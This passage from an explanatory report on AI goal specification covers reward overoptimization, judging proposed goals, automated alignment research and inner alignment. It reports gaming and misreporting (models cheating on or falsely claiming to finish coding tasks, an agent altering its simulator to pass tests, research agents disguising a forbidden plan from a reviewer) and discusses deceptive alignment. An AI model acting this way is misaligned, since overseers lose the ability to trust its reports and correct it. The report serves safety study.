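The agent received this on top of the ordinary reward for completing its task.

Metoyer tested 120 candidate rewards from each of two search methods. One method chose candidates at random, and the other, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary method that concentrates on the kinds of candidate that have done well so far. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate on two small grid-world tasks, using three random seeds per task, for 1,440 training runs in all. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over all of training. Metoyer then retrained agents with the three best candidates from each method on ten fresh seeds per task, which took another 120 runs.

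Metoyer published the search procedure and the main final tests before seeing any search results. This pre-registration made it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards or leave out a failed prediction.

| Method | Score during the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
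| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three random-search finalists beat all three CMA-ES finalists on fresh seeds. The CMA-ES scores fell, which looks like the winner's curse, but the random-search scores rose even though those finalists were also the best of 120. Metoyer suggests that the fresh seeds may have differed in difficulty from the original ones, but didn't test either explanation.

The best CMA-ES finalist did well on a third task that the search had never used. Agents trained with it had an average success rate of 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the best random-search reward, 0.064 for a novelty bonus and 0.004 for the task reward alone. But only 4 of 20 agents had mastered the task by the end of training. Agents trained with a reward that Metoyer had designed earlier, with events chosen by hand for this task, had an average success rate of 0.768, and all 20 mastered the task.

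Metoyer then added an action that set every need to zero. In new training runs on one of the original tasks, the success rate averaged 0.829 without this reset action and 0.136 with it. With the reset action, the reward found by the search therefore did worse than the task reward alone, which had produced a success rate of 0.286 in a separate set of runs.

The winning numbers help explain the collapse. A single event emptied each of the needs for picking up, dropping and operating things, and they never refilled. Pressing reset at the start of an episode gave the agent the drive's entire reward, about 0.64 points, and left no extra reward for picking up a key or opening a door. The drives had probably helped agents learn by rewarding those steps. Late in training, agents used the reset for 7.9% of their actions, less often than an agent acting at random would, so the loss of this guidance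 seems a better explanation than compulsive pressing.

The study was small, and its computing cost roughly $30. It used three grid-world tasks and one learning algorithm, and it tested the reset on only one reward and one task. It can't show how often a goal found by search would fail in this way, but the search could not favour a reward that resisted an exploit the search never encountered. Metoyer recommends that the search include the exploits designers can foresee, which would still leave out unforeseen ones.

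### How reward models fail under pressure

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this problem for reward models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled with those scores, then optimized language models to score highly on the smaller models.

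In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The true score $R$ rose at first and then fell, and it fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

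The errors in the first worked example couldn't have caused the fall, because under that example's assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where the extra length helps.

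Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The size of the language model made little difference, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other research in which more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true one, so the effect of capability is still unclear.

Later work has shown that the curve can take other shapes. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward in best-of-$n$ sampling changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows the reward to rise throughout.

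Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback to the picture. In their model, the most that optimization can gain is approximately

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$ sets the limit, so once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, more optimization can't make up for too little feedback. More feedback raises the limit slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

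They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The highest true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some settings. The result implies that designers need more feedback to try more candidates safely. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the number of candidates should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

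True performance can also fall early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

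### How much a fixed goal would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a goal needs to contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider goals that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, with the goal of reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes.

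In the simplest version of their theorem, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a fraction $u$ of outcomes is safe, a fraction $p$ is attainable, and designers want the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability $v$, the goal must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

bits of information about what they want. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they need to identify enough safe ones to cover the possibilities.

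With $u = 0.01$ and $v = 0.9$, the expression in brackets is about 5.5 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the goal needs 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. If only one in $10^{15}$ is attainable, the goal needs almost 700 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases would need far more.

The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Both assumptions seem too pessimistic, because a rule such as "don't cause a blackout" covers a huge variety of outcomes, and language models generalize human judgements widely. The result is still a good reason to doubt that designers could make a fixed goal safe by patching one failure at a time.

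### Fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. In the first worked example, a second test with a new, independent error would give the top scorer of 1,000 candidates an average score of 2.3, its true average value, instead of 4.6. Metoyer's fresh seeds served the same purpose.

A fresh test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The one-transaction schedule could have passed the same faulty check on any number of new workloads, and more seeds would not have shown what the reset action would do. A fresh test also stops being fresh if designers use it to choose among many candidates, because it then becomes part of the search.

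Developers of language models can collect new human feedback on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds of retraining would raise the final true score by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from ten to twenty. Their estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Retraining also doesn't remove the part of the problem caused by random noise.

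### Several criteria

Averaging several tests makes it harder for a candidate to win by exploiting one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of $J$ AI judges. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of the panel's average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

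In the first worked example, averaging the scores of ten judges with independent errors would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would be worth 3.1 instead of 2.3. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 0.55 and the winner would be worth 2.6. Adding more judges, however many, would raise this by less than 0.1, because averaging doesn't remove an error that the judges share.

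Agreement among judges can't rule out a shared error. If every judge overrates confident answers by two points, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can tell these two cases apart using only the scores, so designers need an outside check. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel.

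Experiments also show that combining evaluators does not fully prevent exploitation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones but still shared some faults. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems using scores from a panel of AI evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the panel's scores kept rising.

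### Limited optimization

Designers can also stop the search before it finds the worst exploits. In the example with the bug, searching through 100 candidates gave better results than searching 10 or 1,000, but designers would need to know roughly how common the exploit was to choose that number. Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds a good stopping point, but it needs examples with true rewards as well as proxy rewards. Getting the true rewards is practical for arithmetic, where people can check the answers, but much harder for a goal whose effects nobody has seen.

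Another common limit is a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. A policy can then behave normally almost all the time but occasionally exploit an enormous error, which gives it a very high average proxy reward with a tiny KL divergence. A small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance in practice either. The legal model's accuracy had already fallen to 0.33 when its KL divergence was only about 0.007.

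Marklund and colleagues prove that even a goal containing very little information about what people want can do some good if designers limit optimization by the right amount. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that amount. Limiting optimization also means losing some of the benefits of a capable AI, possibly including the unusual solutions people wanted it for.

### Uncertainty about the goal

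Discounting every score equally doesn't help an agent that knows its test is unreliable. Halving every score in the first worked example would leave the same candidate in first place. The agent needs to know which scores are less reliable. Suppose one candidate scores 4.6, with an error variance of 3 for candidates of its kind, and another scores 3.0, with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected values are 4.6/4 = 1.15 and 3.0/1.5 = 2, so the agent should choose the second.

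*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a similar idea, pessimistic selection, for best-of-$n$ sampling. Such methods depend on recognizing where a test is likely to be wrong. That may be possible for candidates unlike anything in the training data, but the one-transaction schedule received full marks for validity.

An uncertain agent can also ask people what they want, as the sandwich drone did. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its goal from people's feedback and answers while it works. Their theorem assumes a fixed goal, so it would not apply to such an agent. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

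The agent would at least have to consider the right possibilities. The care robot could ask which of its three candidate goals was right, but none of them involves the daughter's visit, so it would have no reason to ask about the visit before sedating the woman.

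## Whether people or models can judge a proposed goal

Several proposals so far end with somebody inspecting the result. People would read Hobson's postcard of code, a Last Judge would look at the future that CEV produced, and a nurse could cross out a bad rule in a constitution. These plans all rely on the hope that recognizing a good goal is easier than inventing one. If it is, designers could let a capable AI propose goals and decide for themselves which to accept.

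Judging a proposed goal for a powerful AI system may not be easier than inventing one, though judging is often easier in other areas. It takes a while to find the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand, but only seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Most people can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write one.

### Why proofs are easier to judge

A mathematician who asks an AI for a proof doesn't have to trust the AI if the proof is written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker can then test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects an invalid step however convincing the explanation around it sounds. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

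To check a goal in this way, designers would need a formal statement for the AI to prove, such as "a system that pursues this goal will cause only outcomes that people would endorse". Nobody knows how to formalize "outcomes that people would endorse", so the circularity problem returns. The proof would also need a formal model of the world the system acts in.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proofs, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. People can still make some fuzzy judgements reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They write about alignment research in general, but judging a goal for a very capable AI seems to be a task of this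 kind.

Some goals are as easy to judge as the photograph. Anyone can reject "minimize human suffering" once somebody points out that killing everyone painlessly would achieve it. Goals are harder to judge when they have survived all the objections people could think of.

### Consequences nobody has seen

One obstacle to judging a proposed goal is that its consequences appear only when a capable system pursues it. In most fields, people can make poor judgements for years and still make progress, because later results expose their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But if developers wrongly approve an AI system, they may learn of their mistake through a catastrophe.

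The best reply is that people can judge a goal by a forecast of its consequences. An AI could describe what a powerful system would probably do with a proposed goal, and people could reject the goal if they disliked what they read. The nurse would reject the care robot's comfort goal once she read that the robot would sedate the woman through her daughter's visit. People already judge proposed laws and contracts this way.

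The forecast has to mention the visit, though, and a powerful system could do far more things than anyone has time to read about. Whoever writes the forecast must be honest and must choose which consequences to include, a choice that already requires some idea of what people care about.

Designers could reduce the harm from a mistake by limiting the system's powers and keeping the ability to replace its goal. But they would then learn how a limited system behaves, which may be of little help in predicting how a powerful one would behave.

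### Tests on weaker systems

Suppose the care robot has the comfort goal but no access to medicines. For two years it fetches blankets, adjusts pillows and calls the nurse without making a mistake. Then it gets the key to the drug cabinet, and sedation becomes the most reliable way to keep the woman comfortable. The two years of tests showed only that the goal was safe while the robot had no access to drugs.

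Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that developers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on systems weaker than people. Misbehaviour in those systems is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on them may fail on systems that do neither.

One reply is to move in small steps. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps people assess the next, and the hope is that the difference between generations stays small enough for this to work. This should catch problems that grow gradually, but it would help less in the robot example, where the best option changed all at once. Designers can at least decide when to give the robot a key, but they have less control over when a new model will first generate a dangerous plan.

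Another reply is to learn how judgement carries over from easy cases to hard ones. For example, researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would become good at designing new experiments on honesty. Bowkis and colleagues object that if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, this training may not help. Researchers could find out only by judging the new experiments, which is the task they already found difficult.

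Researchers could study the problem in cases where somebody already knows the answer. They could choose questions that experts can judge and other people can't, then see whether a method helps the non-experts reach the experts' answers. They could also use finished research projects whose results are too recent for a model to have learned. To test judgments about goals in a similar way, they might give a model the targets that a hospital once set for its staff and ask it to predict the side effects, which are now on record. That would be a useful test of forecasting, but it couldn't cover a goal pursued by something more capable than any hospital.

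### Proposals that persuade

The third obstacle is that an AI proposing goals may learn to produce whatever persuades its judges, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. Suppose it drafts 100 flawed goals, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 with an obvious flaw but only 20% of the 50 with a subtle one. They approve 5 of the first group and 40 of the second, so 89% of the approved flawed goals have the subtle flaw. If developers then train the AI on those approvals, it will learn to propose more goals with that flaw.

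This is one reason Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers won't think to look for. In one of their examples, a research agent saves a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test could see. Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. According to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples.

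The best response is to make it harder for the proposer to persuade the judge, by breaking the judgement into smaller questions or giving the proposer an opponent. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, which AISI defines as the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly even when people can't efficiently judge what the systems do.

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. Instead of asking the nurse whether comfort is a safe goal for the robot, designers could ask:

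- What could the robot do to make the woman more comfortable?
- Would sedating her all afternoon count as success?
- Would she miss anything that matters to her?
- Is that acceptable?

A pharmacist could help with the first question, and anyone who can read the goal could answer the second. The nurse and the woman would have to answer the others.

In a debate, one model defends the goal and another attacks it. The attacker might say that the robot will use sedatives, and the defender might reply that the goal forbids this because an unconscious person isn't comfortable. The judge then only has to check how the goal defines comfort. The hope is that a false argument has at least one weak step, and that a capable opponent will find it. People could then judge arguments that they couldn't check in full.

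Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing versions of these methods assume a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree on some of the questions. In the care home, the woman and the nurse might never agree on the last question. Decomposition is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that will be true in alignment research.

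The other problem is how to combine the answers. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking that a goal is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and ten analyses each favour "safe" by two to one. If the analyses are independent, the odds that the goal is safe become $2^{10}$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one, which would make the odds only 2 to 1. A reviewer who treated them as independent would then be almost certain that the goal was safe when it had a one in three chance of being unsafe.

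Copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they may also share blind spots. If neither side in the debate thinks of the daughter's visit, the judge will hear a fair argument that leaves out the fact that mattered.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

AI systems already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and giving in to requests designed to get round safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

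The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing half the gap on both would give 0.5, but closing 90% on one and nothing on the other would give 0, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark alone.

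The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is some evidence against the worry about weak systems, although the larger models were far from the frontier and the failures were of the same kind.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. The researchers proposed 30, covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting them from a human idea didn't help.

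The comparison favours the agents because they could see their results and try again, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

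In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result, from only about 2,400 training examples, was 65% on an alignment audit in which one AI invents test situations and another grades the responses. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

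None of this required the agents to judge whether a goal was good. Much like a proof checker, the benchmarks scored every method regardless of how well the agent argued for it. People had also defined failure beforehand. Sycophancy, for instance, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. As in the robotics searches, the agents could fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. A goal for a powerful AI has no such score, and designers might get only one attempt.

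Even good benchmarks missed some of the methods' effects. The methods had to pass a check for serious damage to the models' general abilities. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, but still passed because the check's samples were too small to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues also found that improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a result that generalized. To judge a goal, people would need to know which set of measurements was broad enough, and they could learn that only if they had another way to recognize success.

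Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to hide it from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

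### Predicting what experts prefer

A better test of judgement is to ask models which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with proposals for AI safety research, which usually have no scores to compare, and uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs.

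Other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but most models gained little or nothing from extra reasoning.

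Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this kind of judgement, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions, where this bias mattered less. Changing the order of the two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

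The test may understate what both people and models can do. The published schedule gave the researchers 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong calculated. Another commenter wondered whether the models would have done better with their own discussion stage. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

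The researchers' own disagreements matter more for judging goals. Before discussion, and before Baig and colleagues selected the confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone had a strong and confident preference. Misread proposals caused 17% of the disagreements, and discussion can clear those up. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

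People would have the same kinds of disagreement about a goal, over what a powerful system would do with it and how much each consequence matters. A model that matched the experts perfectly would be useful because it could give their opinion quickly and cheaply, but it would also repeat their mistakes. TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows how often the experts were right.

### Taking a reward apart

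People might judge a goal better if they could read it. Nobody can tell what a reward model rewards by looking at its weights. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduce Obj-Disco, a method for describing such a reward as a short list of objectives in plain English. In its simplest form, the description is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) \approx w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y)$$

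Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and each $r_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one objective, such as "give specific advice". A language model assigns that score by reading the objective's description. The weight $w_i$ measures how strongly the reward depends on the objective.

Obj-Disco needs the reward and a series of saved copies of the language model from different stages of training. It builds the list one objective at a time:

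1. It looks for prompts where the current list explains the reward worst.
2. It shows a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and asks for a description of the main trend.
3. Of the objectives proposed, it chooses the one that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that several other models can score answers consistently from the description, and that average scores for the objective change in a predictable way during training. If either check fails, it discards the objective.

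The algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best single addition at each step without searching every combination. In this made-up example, a reward model gives four answers the rewards in the second column. The other columns show how much reward is still unexplained after each addition.

| Answer | Reward | After "be specific" (0.35) | After "be long" (0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and short | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
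| Vague and long | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Specific and long | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Specific, long and helpful with a crime | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

After the first addition, the three answers with unexplained reward are all long, which suggests the second objective. After that, only the answer about the crime still has unexplained reward, and a language model reading it might propose "be more willing to discuss illegal acts".

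The weights in the example come from a real case, in which the researchers trained a language model with an open-source reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, then ran Obj-Disco on the result. The objectives found in one run included specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). Nothing in the reward model's name suggested the last of these, and a person could easily have missed it when reading samples.

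The researchers repeated the analysis 34 times, and Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of the runs. A simpler method that asked a language model for all the objectives at once never found one. A list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance revealed one in 44.1% of runs. A single run of Obj-Disco would therefore have had about a 41% chance of missing the misaligned objective. If runs are independent, three of them would all miss it only 7% of the time, so repeating the search seems well worth the extra computation.

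### What the list leaves out

The paper reports that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of reward behaviour. To measure this, the researchers trained a new model using only the objectives on the list, then scored its answers with the original reward. The new model earned over 90% as much reward as a model trained directly on the original. This does not mean that the list explains 90% of the reward.

The ratio can also be high because the model scored well before any training. If it scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 after training on the original reward, an empty list of objectives would give a ratio of 75%. Better evidence comes from a study in which people saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the Obj-Disco model's answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 20.6% for the untrained model. The list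 clearly captures some of the original trained model's behavior, but people often chose a different answer as the closest match.

A list can account for nearly all the reward a model earns and still leave out something dangerous. Suppose a reward model scores responses from 0 to 1 and gives a 1 for helping with a poisoning, and one in 10,000 conversations includes such a request. Leaving this out of the list would change the average reward calculated from it by at most 0.0001. Obj-Disco looks for unexplained reward in a random sample of prompts, and a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such request.

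The checks in the fourth step also remove some incentives that people might want to know about. An incentive that no short sentence describes would fail the test for consistent scoring, and one that suddenly began to affect behaviour late in training might fail the test for a predictable trend. If the language models that propose and score objectives all miss the same objective, the list will omit it. Obj-Disco studies only answers that the model gave during training, so it has no direct evidence about answers that the reward would favour but the model never gave, which a stronger search might find.

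People may also fail to understand a readable list. In another study, people saw examples that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective and tried to pick the right description from four. They succeeded 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random.

Obj-Disco is therefore more useful for rejecting a goal than for approving one. If a developer finds an incentive to help with crimes, that is a good reason to change the reward, even if the list of incentives is incomplete. Finding nothing wrong shows only that the main incentives on the sampled prompts look acceptable to the models and people who checked them.

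## Why a system may not adopt the goal that was found

Suppose a search found a perfect goal for the care robot. The goal scores every possible afternoon correctly, including the one when the robot sedates the woman through her daughter's visit, and it settles the woman's disagreement with the nurse in a way both accept. The designers then train the robot on this goal. The robot may still learn to pursue a different one, because training adjusts behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

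Let $U(s,a)$ be the perfect score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $D$ be the range of situations that come up in training. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[U(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

Two policies that act alike throughout $D$ get the same $J$, like the two predictors that behaved identically in a secure simulation. For example, one robot might care about the woman's welfare, while another might want only to stay in use and behave well because the designers scrap robots that don't. Both fetch her blanket when she is cold, but the second might behave differently once it realized that nobody could replace it any more.

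Designers can't tell these robots apart by improving $U$, since $U$ is already perfect. They can by widening $D$, but only to the extent that they can stage situations in which the robots would act differently. If such a situation comes up once in ten million episodes, a training run of a million episodes has about a 10% chance of including it. Designers can't safely stage a situation in which the robot really is beyond their control, and a capable robot might recognize an imitation.

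### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem. It separates two questions that the word "alignment" had often covered without distinction. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment concerns whether the goal the trained system pursues matches the training objective. A perfect result from a search for goals would solve only outer alignment.

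In the paper's strict sense, inner alignment applies only to a trained system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap or a thermostat has no inner alignment problem because it has no such objective. Many researchers now use "inner alignment" more loosely, for any system that seems to have learned the wrong goal.

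*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a simple case from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward reasonably captured what the designers wanted, but running to the right earned the same reward during training.

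Researchers can't yet reliably predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove the agents' behaviour. This is a concern even when designers choose a goal carefully, because the features an agent picks up on easily may not be the ones they intended.

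### What evolution suggests

Human evolution is the usual example of an inner alignment failure. For billions of years, natural selection has applied a single criterion, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind. Yet it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, and who use contraception. Few men are desperate to donate to sperm banks, although it would be an easy way to father dozens of children. Wanting these other things used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, so there was little selection pressure for people to want descendants as such instead.

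Bostrom listed evolutionary selection among the ways to give an AI values, but he warned in *Superintelligence* that a powerful search might find agents that satisfy its formal criterion but not its designers' expectations. The inner alignment problem adds to this risk, because an agent could meet even a perfect criterion throughout its evolution and still want something else. Bostrom also pointed out that evolving minds on a large scale could involve a great deal of suffering.

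There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the analogy with evolution. Evolution changes genes, and the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, and developers also choose the training data. Training may therefore be more like a person's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of the species. *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), is mostly pessimistic, but its author makes a more hopeful point in the comments. People's higher reasoning seems fairly well aligned with the older parts of the brain that supply their drives, even though neither is well aligned with reproduction. The author adds that nobody knows how much evolution this alignment required.

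Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have aimed for it. A language model does have a concept of what its developers want, so it could adopt that as its goal. But it also has a concept of the program that grades its answers, so training could teach it to aim for good grades.

Finally, people aren't as badly misaligned with evolution as the example implies. Most parents love their children, and there are over eight billion of us. The mismatch grew much wider once people had contraception, but that doesn't weaken the analogy overall, because a powerful AI would also have options that it never had in training. Evolution proves that an accurate criterion can produce agents with other goals, but one case is a poor guide to how often this would happen in machine learning.

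### Candidates with goals of their own

Most of the candidates in this report's examples couldn't want anything. Singh and colleagues' rewards were sets of four numbers, and a constitution is a text. But in a search through programs or trained networks, a candidate may itself be an agent.

Hobson expects a search over two-player games to discover minimax, which is itself a search method with winning as its objective. His demand for short code and varied worlds favours programs of this kind, since one planner can replace a long list of responses. Minimax is safe because people can read its objective and it only chooses moves in a game. If a neural network had learned to plan, people might not be able to read its objective, and its actions might not be limited to a game. Hobson's premise of non-malign optimization wouldn't help, because it covers the AI doing the search and not the programs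 that the search returns.

A search for reward functions trains an agent on each candidate. The reward functions are inert, but if the agents were highly capable, each might have its own goals. An agent that understood the test and had the goal of being deployed would have a reason to score well, whatever its other goals were. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Choosing the highest scorer would not remove such agents, so the search might recommend a reward function that had produced one.

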